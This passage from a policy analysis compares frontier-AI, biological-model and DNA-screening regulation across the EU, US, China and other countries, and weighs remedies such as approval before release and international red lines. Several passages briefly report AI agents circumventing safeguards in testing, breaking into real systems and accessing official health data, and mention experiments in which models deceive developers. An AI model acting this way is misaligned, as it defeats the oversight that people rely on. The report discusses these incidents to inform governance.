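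For specialised models, safeguards come almost entirely from the developer. EvolutionaryScale says it removed viruses and certain toxins from the training data of the small ESM3 model before releasing it. No law required this sensible precaution, and other people can train the published model on the data that the company left out. The EU's export controls cover some biotechnology equipment but, according to Qureshi and colleagues, do not list biological AI models.

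### Screening orders for DNA

Unlike regulating models, screening DNA orders works wherever the design came from. A supplier compares each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it.

According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), private organisations took the first voluntary steps towards screening after scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and developed screening software in the mid-2000s. The US health department later recommended screening to suppliers and to makers of benchtop synthesisers, which produce DNA in the customer's own laboratory. Under a 2024 framework, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, federally funded scientists were to buy only from suppliers that screened.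 In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains how it will work:

1. A supplier qualifies by screening all but very short orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check its customers and keep records for at least eight years.
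2. The screening service reports suspicious orders directly to authorities such as the FBI.
3. Scientists with federal money for life sciences may buy DNA and benchtop machines only from qualified suppliers. New machines must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
4. A scientist who breaks the rule can lose the funding at once and become ineligible for up to five years. The violation can also count against the scientist's institution.

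This is much stronger than the 2024 framework, which relied on suppliers' own declarations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports, citing an article in *Science*, that Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change real progress. But Endy doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work, and the policy makes NIST's duties depend on funding.

The larger weakness is that only federally funded buyers have to comply. A federally funded university virologist, whose employer and research the government already knows, must buy a hazardous sequence from a supplier that screens, while a private individual can buy the same sequence from any company willing to sell it. The rule applies to the customers least likely to be terrorists because the government's power over them comes from its grants. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening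 Policies in the US* notes that California has further requirements for its public universities, but these affect much the same group of people.

Some suppliers will screen all customers because that is simpler than running two systems, but a company with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. ARI quotes Emily Leproust, who runs the supplier Twist Bioscience, as saying that "the vast majority of DNA synthesis companies are good actors", but a malicious customer needs to find only one company that is not a good actor.

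### The bills before Congress and the EU

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would close most of this gap. U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill in January. The Commerce Department would have a year to write rules requiring every company that sells synthetic DNA, or benchtop machines that make it, to people in the United States to screen orders and customers. Auditors would place random test orders to see whether suppliers caught them, and suppliers would share information so that no one could avoid detection by splitting an order among them. A court could order a company to stop breaking the rules and pay up to $750,000.

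The bill would cover foreign companies with American customers but not American companies that sell only abroad. NTI wants Congress to cover sales to foreign customers too. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, thinks that American requirements could spread screening to other countries anyway, because suppliers everywhere want access to the American market.

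The bill has broad support. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation for the whole market, and in June scientists, security experts and former White House officials signed GEN's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Yet neither the Senate bill nor its House counterpart appears to have passed. NTI now hopes for a combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce the legislation then, because unfinished bills expire when a Congress ends.

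The European Commission included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, according to ARI, but the EU does not appear to have adopted the regulation that contains the screening rules. Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported a June agreement on a companion directive, which concerns genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs, as the Cyprus News Agency explained.

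China's Biosecurity Law instead requires buyers to register purchases of equipment and biological agents that are on a control list, and it bars private individuals from buying them. The law does not expressly require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

Even a successful law will leave some risk. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder that also supported the novice trial. By 2030 it wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even these ambitious targets would leave some suppliers that do not screen and some that make mistakes. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that pathogens can also be altered without starting from synthetic DNA, and called for more spending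 on vaccines and hospital preparedness as well.

### What the law requires and what it leaves to companies

| | Binding law | Company policy | No clear duty to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Risk assessment in the EU; published safety frameworks in California | Where to set danger thresholds; whether to filter answers | What others do with a published model after changing it |
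| Specialised models | Ordinary weapons and laboratory law, which binds users more than developers | Removing dangerous data; restricting access | Whether a new model could help make a weapon |
| Synthetic DNA | American rules for federally funded buyers, now being phased in | Screening of private customers | Orders from private customers to suppliers that choose not to screen |

The EU has the highest grade on the coverage scale for weapons uplift, but only for models that Article 55 covers. Its grade for specialised biological models is "named in advice only", because the Act's preamble names the danger but no clear duty follows. The United States and China get that lower grade for both kinds of model, except that California imposes binding duties on frontier developers.

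A company's own rules can be stricter than any of these laws. Anthropic applies safeguards at its lower threshold, although no American statute specifies that threshold. But a company can change its rules when a competitor releases a better model, and a university group or start-up that publishes a protein model may have no such rules.

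## Do framings cause the gaps, and what would close them?

Neither EU, American nor Chinese law clearly requires a start-up that publishes a protein model in December 2026 to check whether it is dangerous, even though the three jurisdictions start from different ideas of what is dangerous. This shared gap is one reason to doubt that framing decides what a law covers.

The claim that framings cause the gaps can be tested against three predictions. If it is true, we would expect a law based on individuals' rights to leave out catastrophic risks, because nobody can identify the victims in advance. We would expect a law based on state security to bind developers, because they hold the technology that hostile actors want. We would also expect regulators working under a sectoral framing to miss the general-purpose model behind the products they inspect.

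| Law or policy | Framing | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2021 proposal | Rights-based | Omits catastrophic risks | No rules for general-purpose models |
| EU AI Act, as passed in 2024 | Rights-based | Omits catastrophic risks | Binding duties on developers of the largest models |
| Council of Europe convention | Rights-based | Omits catastrophic risks | Doesn't mention them |
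| US order of 2023 | Security-based | Binds developers | Developers had to report safety tests |
| US federal policy since January 2025 | Security-based | Binds developers | No standing duty to test or report |
| China's binding rules | Security-based | Bind developers | Strict on public opinion, unclear on weapons |
| Britain | Sectoral | Misses the model | No duty on developers, though a government institute tests models |

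The predictions fail for the EU law now in force and for current American policy, the two cases that matter most for frontier models. American policy had a security-based framing in 2023 and still does, so the framing cannot explain why the duty to report tests disappeared when President Trump rescinded the order. In the EU, lawmakers added the second track for the largest models because ChatGPT had made the first draft look incomplete. They could do this without rethinking the whole law, and the rest of the Act kept its rights-based framing.

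Framing better explains a law's first draft and its details, such as why model tests under the American order of June 2026 cover only hacking ability. It seems to set a default that lawmakers follow until something pushes them away from it.

Seven cases cannot settle whether framings cause the gaps, and famous contrasts can mislead, as Hammitt and colleagues' random sample of risks showed. The argument would also be circular if it classed a law as security-based because the law lists security threats. A law's legal basis is a safer guide to its framing. The 2023 order counts as security-based because it relied on a national defence statute, even though it also named loss of control.

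### Lobbying and rivalry between states

New York provides good evidence that industry pressure weakens these laws. The pressure reduced the RAISE Act's demands on developers, removing its audit requirement and most of its maximum penalties, but the act still names weapons uplift and loss of control as dangers.

AI companies do not always get the rules they want, or agree on what those rules should be. The EU adopted binding duties for general-purpose models over the objections of France (home of the developer Mistral), Germany and Italy. Anthropic and OpenAI did not oppose the Illinois act.

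Competition between governments pushes in the same direction as lobbying, because a government that believes it is in a race has a reason to avoid duties that might slow its own companies. On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Competition fits American federal policy since 2025 better than framing does, but it fits California badly, because the state is home to several of the leading developers and was the first to pass such a law.

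### Uncertainty about the risks

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) acknowledges that there is no agreement on how to identify and measure the risks of frontier AI, when they will arise or how to respond. Many of the laws make developers disclose what they know but leave the acceptable level of risk open, because lawmakers don't know where to set it. Uncertainty explains this similarity better than it explains the differences between countries, since officials in Brussels, Washington and Beijing can read much the same research.

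It may instead increase the influence of framing. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts how American agencies in the 1970s produced very different risk estimates from the same studies of chemicals because they made different statistical assumptions. In 1983 a National Research Council report, known as the Red Book, tried to settle these disputes by separating the assessment of a risk from the decision about what to do. The disputes continued, and the essay concludes that whoever controls the default assumptions determines the conclusions. Officials rely on such defaults when evidence is thin, and a framing consists partly of them.

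Regulators' uncertainty also depends on what companies publish. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont linked low doses of PFAS, the "forever chemicals", to enlarged livers in rats, and the company suppressed the evidence. AI developers likewise hold most of the evidence about their unreleased models, so a government that waits for proof depends partly on developers to disclose it.

### Waiting for a disaster

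Safety laws often follow disasters. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) write that a 1906 American law let the government inspect and remove drugs only once they were on sale. In 1937, a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people, which helped to bring in review before sale that decade. A later crisis helped to bring in a 1962 requirement to prove that drugs were effective. Researchers at Chatham House, cited by Schwab and colleagues, think that meaningful global coordination on AI will become feasible only after a cross-border crisis.

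But a disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for regulation. The EU passed its rules for the largest models without one, and EPA did not add ammonium nitrate to its list of regulated substances after an explosion killed 15 people in West, Texas.

The summer of 2026 was a test of how governments respond when AI agents break into real systems but kill nobody. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at that September's UN General Debate, up from five in 2022. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the Finnish and Norwegian leaders cited AI systems that had circumvented safeguards during testing. Within weeks there were declarations and a promised hotline between Washington and Beijing. As of early December, no government appears to have responded with a new binding duty on developers.

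### Models built in other countries

Most governments have no frontier developer to regulate. The analyst Anton Leicht, whose case Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks these states should concentrate on how AI is deployed at home. He argues that international agreements cannot bind a US government that treats sovereignty over its AI industry as a strategic imperative. In his view, rules that reached foreign technology companies worked when the subject attracted little political attention, but it now attracts a great deal. He also thinks these states are losing leverage because they absorb AI's disruption and capture few of its gains.

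Another argument is that the EU's AI rules may not spread abroad as its data protection law did, because the costs of complying are different. Companies rebuilt their systems to meet the data protection law and then had no reason to maintain a weaker version elsewhere, whereas an AI company can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents only for Europe. However, Schwab and colleagues report the view that the EU's Code of Practice calls for measures in the model itself, which would be costly to vary by country. If so, European rules could still protect people elsewhere, but only where they change the model.

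Jurisdiction explains less of the regulatory gaps than Leicht's case suggests. The EU has no developer above California's compute threshold but still binds developers, as does South Korea. The US federal government has authority over most of the leading companies but imposes no standing duty on them. Market size probably matters more, since a company loses much less by leaving a small country than by leaving the EU.

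Leicht's advice suits harms that come through a local customer, such as a hospital or ministry, but it would do little against a model that escapes from a test. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister revealed in September that one of OpenAI's agents had got into official health data. Duties on Australian deployers would not have governed how OpenAI contained its agents.

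### Are the gaps justified?

Some people think there is little to fix. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). More careful sceptics argue that the evidence is weak and existing law is good enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan call the dangerous properties of models "murky and contested", and note disagreement about whether experiments in which models deceive their developers predict behaviour elsewhere. Many foreseeable misuses, such as identity fraud, are already crimes. Libertarian critics would rely on self-regulation, liability and general duties of care.

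The argument from weak evidence has some support. The trial with novices found no significant benefit from AI in laboratory work, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. But weak evidence is a better argument against strict limits than against duties to test and report. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves favour a law on large developers, partly because it would help the public and the government learn how serious the risks are.

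As for existing law, Carpenter and Ezell point out that lawsuits and regulatory approval coexist in many industries, so the usefulness of one doesn't rule out the other. A lawsuit would also come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

Another objection is that frontier risks distract from harms already under way. The forever-chemicals essay argues that companies exploit the difficulty of measuring frontier systems to divert attention from narrower systems, such as discriminatory hiring tools. That is a good reason to enforce the hiring-tool rules that the EU has just postponed, but it doesn't justify leaving pathogens out of AI regulation.

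### A ban by purpose

The proposed remedies assume different causes. If gaps arise because lawmakers write lists and new dangers fall outside them, the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, offers an alternative. Its lists of chemicals, called schedules, mainly determine what governments must declare and inspectors must check. Under the treaty's general purpose criterion, the ban itself covers any toxic chemical or precursor unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose.

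Chlorine, for example, is not on any of the schedules. A water company may keep tonnes of it to disinfect drinking water, but the same gas is a chemical weapon if an army intends to drop it on a town. The criterion also covers chemicals that the drafters had never heard of. In 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any schedule. The Convention already banned it as a weapon, and governments added Novichoks to the schedules the following year.

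An equivalent rule for AI would ban anyone from training or supplying a model in order to help make a weapon, whatever its size or type. It would cover a small protein model that no compute threshold catches. But it would fail in three ways:

- Developers rarely intend the harm. A company that sells an office assistant has a peaceful purpose even if the assistant can also explain how to make a pathogen.
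- A model has no telling quantity. An inspector who finds 50 tonnes of a nerve agent ingredient at a firm that needs one tonne a year has evidence of intent. The same model file can serve a vaccine laboratory and a terrorist, and copying it costs almost nothing.
- Nobody intends a loss of control. The criterion would not have prevented the explosion in West either, because the owners kept their fertiliser to sell to farmers.

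A rule could keep the open-ended coverage but drop the test of intent. The EU's ban on AI-generated sexual images does this by requiring adequate safeguards. Under a similar rule for weapons, developers would still need to know which safeguards count as adequate.

### Duties before an accident and before a sale

Another cause of the gaps is that AI laws mostly start to apply when a model is released. The EU's Seveso rules on major accidents suggest a remedy, because they apply to a company that holds enough of a dangerous substance, even if it never sells any. An AI version would apply once a company trained or ran a sufficiently capable model. Before OpenAI tested its hacking agents, it would have had to explain how they might get out and what would stop them, and an inspector could have checked their isolation.

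This remedy fits loss of control well, and it would end the dispute over whether EU law reaches unreleased models. It would do less to stop people from using released models to build weapons. It would also need a threshold, and officials have no measure of a model's danger comparable to the weight of stored fertiliser. Even Seveso's thresholds would have missed a site like the one in West, Texas.

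If missing evidence is the main cause of the gaps, a duty like the one in REACH, to supply safety data before sale, is a better match. The IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* proposes a stricter duty, under which developers would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross agreed limits, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. A duty triggered only by a sale would miss models that developers keep in-house. There is also no standard test for loss of control, so a strict regulator might have to refuse every advanced model, while a lenient one would accept whatever data the company could produce.

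Chemical regulators are a popular source of ideas for regulating AI. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) searched US federal agencies systematically for useful case studies, scoring them on restrictions, expertise, fines against powerful companies, risk assessment and attention to uncertainty. The EPA came first, with nearly twice the overall score of the second-placed Federal Reserve. However, three of the five measures count words in regulations, and none measures whether the regulations worked. The EPA's record also offers warnings, since its 1989 attempt to ban asbestos failed.

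### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover developers based on company characteristics, such as annual spending on AI research or computing, instead of the compute used for each model.

Their main evidence is a group of models that OpenAI began releasing in September 2024. OpenAI trained o1 to reason through a question before answering, so its performance improved when it had more time to reason. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding, but almost certainly used too little training compute to reach the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Compute is also awkward to measure. If a training run fails halfway and restarts, for example, a law has to specify whether the repeated work counts.

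A company-based trigger would also cover a successor model that another AI system had designed to need less compute, and dangers not tied to a single model, such as an employee sabotaging internal safety systems. But it would not cover a university group that publishes a dangerous protein model on a small budget. Specialised models that could help people build weapons therefore need a separate rule.

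### Approval before release

The most demanding remedy would give a regulator a veto over frontier models, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has over new medicines in the United States. Carpenter and Ezell define this kind of regulation as required testing, with the regulator using the results to decide whether the company may proceed. American AI policy separates the testing from the power to block. California makes large developers publish their tests but gives officials no veto, while the Commerce Department has blocked foreign access to models without requiring any tests.

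The two powers reinforce each other. A drug company tests more thoroughly because it has to satisfy the regulator. It also has a reason to behave well after approval, since its profits depend on getting the next drug approved. An AI company that releases several models a year would have a similar incentive.

Carpenter and Ezell nevertheless doubt that the model would transfer easily, for several reasons:

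- A drug is a fixed molecule, but customers can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools, and a regulator would have to decide when it had become a new product.
- Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can estimate its frequency from large trials. Catastrophic AI risks have no such established indicators.
- A failed drug sits harmlessly on a shelf, whereas someone can steal and use an unreleased model. Approval might therefore have to come before a large training run.
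- Companies could hide tests or train models in a country with weaker rules.

Follow-up is poor even for medicines. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar exists for AI.

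Some of these objections are weaker than they look. Large training runs need data centres, which regulators could monitor. European drug regulation was once more lenient than American regulation, but it became stricter rather than weakening American standards. Carpenter and Ezell treat their doubts as a reason to experiment and learn, not as proof that approval is impossible. They also see a risk in learning slowly, because society may not easily recover from the most severe harms.

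For now, approving particular steps looks more practical than approving whole models. An official can judge much more reliably whether a hacking test is isolated from the internet than whether a model will ever cause a catastrophe.

### Shared definitions of an incident

If governments act only after a disaster, records of near misses might give them a reason to act earlier. Governments would first have to agree on what to report. California and the EU do not agree, and the new channel between Washington and Beijing could have the same problem.

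The two governments announced the channel on 25 and 26 September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, along with a dialogue whose next session was due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The Chinese one refers to "AI incidents" and the American one to "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Others use "super intelligence" to mean AI that surpasses humans, so a literal reader might think the American term excludes a break-in by an ordinary agent. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the visit ended without a formal AI agreement.

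A common definition would take little effort and would not require the governments to trust each other much. But it imposes no limits, and it works only if developers notice and report incidents.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

International prohibitions address rivalry most directly, because a government gives up less by restricting its own developers if its competitors do the same. In September 2025, campaigners at the UN General Assembly launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear limits with robust enforcement. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes. The campaign gives examples, such as bans on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons and on the uncontrolled release of AI agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, but it endorses no specific red line and leaves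 the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

Governments had reached no such agreement by early December 2026, though they had moved closer to the campaign's position in several non-binding texts. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, backed red lines and independent verification in September. His support is further evidence that a concern for rights need not exclude catastrophic risks. Twenty-one countries and the European Commission supported the Finnish and Norwegian call. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the call asks for mandatory testing and raises the possibility of an international oversight body.

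Governments and developers also pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings of serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed and promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French Center for AI Safety, whose director was a lead organiser of the Red Lines campaign, complained that the text was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). In early December, several of the same companies accepted ten further principles drafted in Britain, according to *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse).

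On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The framework would be broader than a set of red lines and would come almost a year after the campaign's deadline. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

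The campaign has therefore missed its main goal, though it helped make the idea respectable. American opposition to global governance is the largest obstacle, and better definitions alone would not remove it. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can close many domestic gaps without waiting for a treaty. That makes sense for incident reporting and testing, but less sense for a ban on a capability, because a developer could escape the ban by moving abroad.

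### A federal ban on superintelligence

The most far-reaching American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Unlike any American law now in force, it would prohibit a kind of AI system because of what it can do, before anyone has used it to cause harm.

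The bill assumes that officials can recognise the forbidden traits in time. Carpenter and Ezell's doubts about measuring catastrophic risk apply more strongly here, because a mistake could ban a useful system or miss a dangerous one. Critics think the definitions already cover existing products, as the article's title suggests.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), this makes strong AI legislation much more likely. The bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it, and any AI bill will need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Casar has said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority. No existing law expressly limits that practice. To ban it, Congress would have to distinguish it from the routine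 use of AI by programmers and researchers.

Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) predicts that the new Congress will hold them and issue subpoenas. Committees could then demand test results and incident records that federal law does not require developers to disclose.
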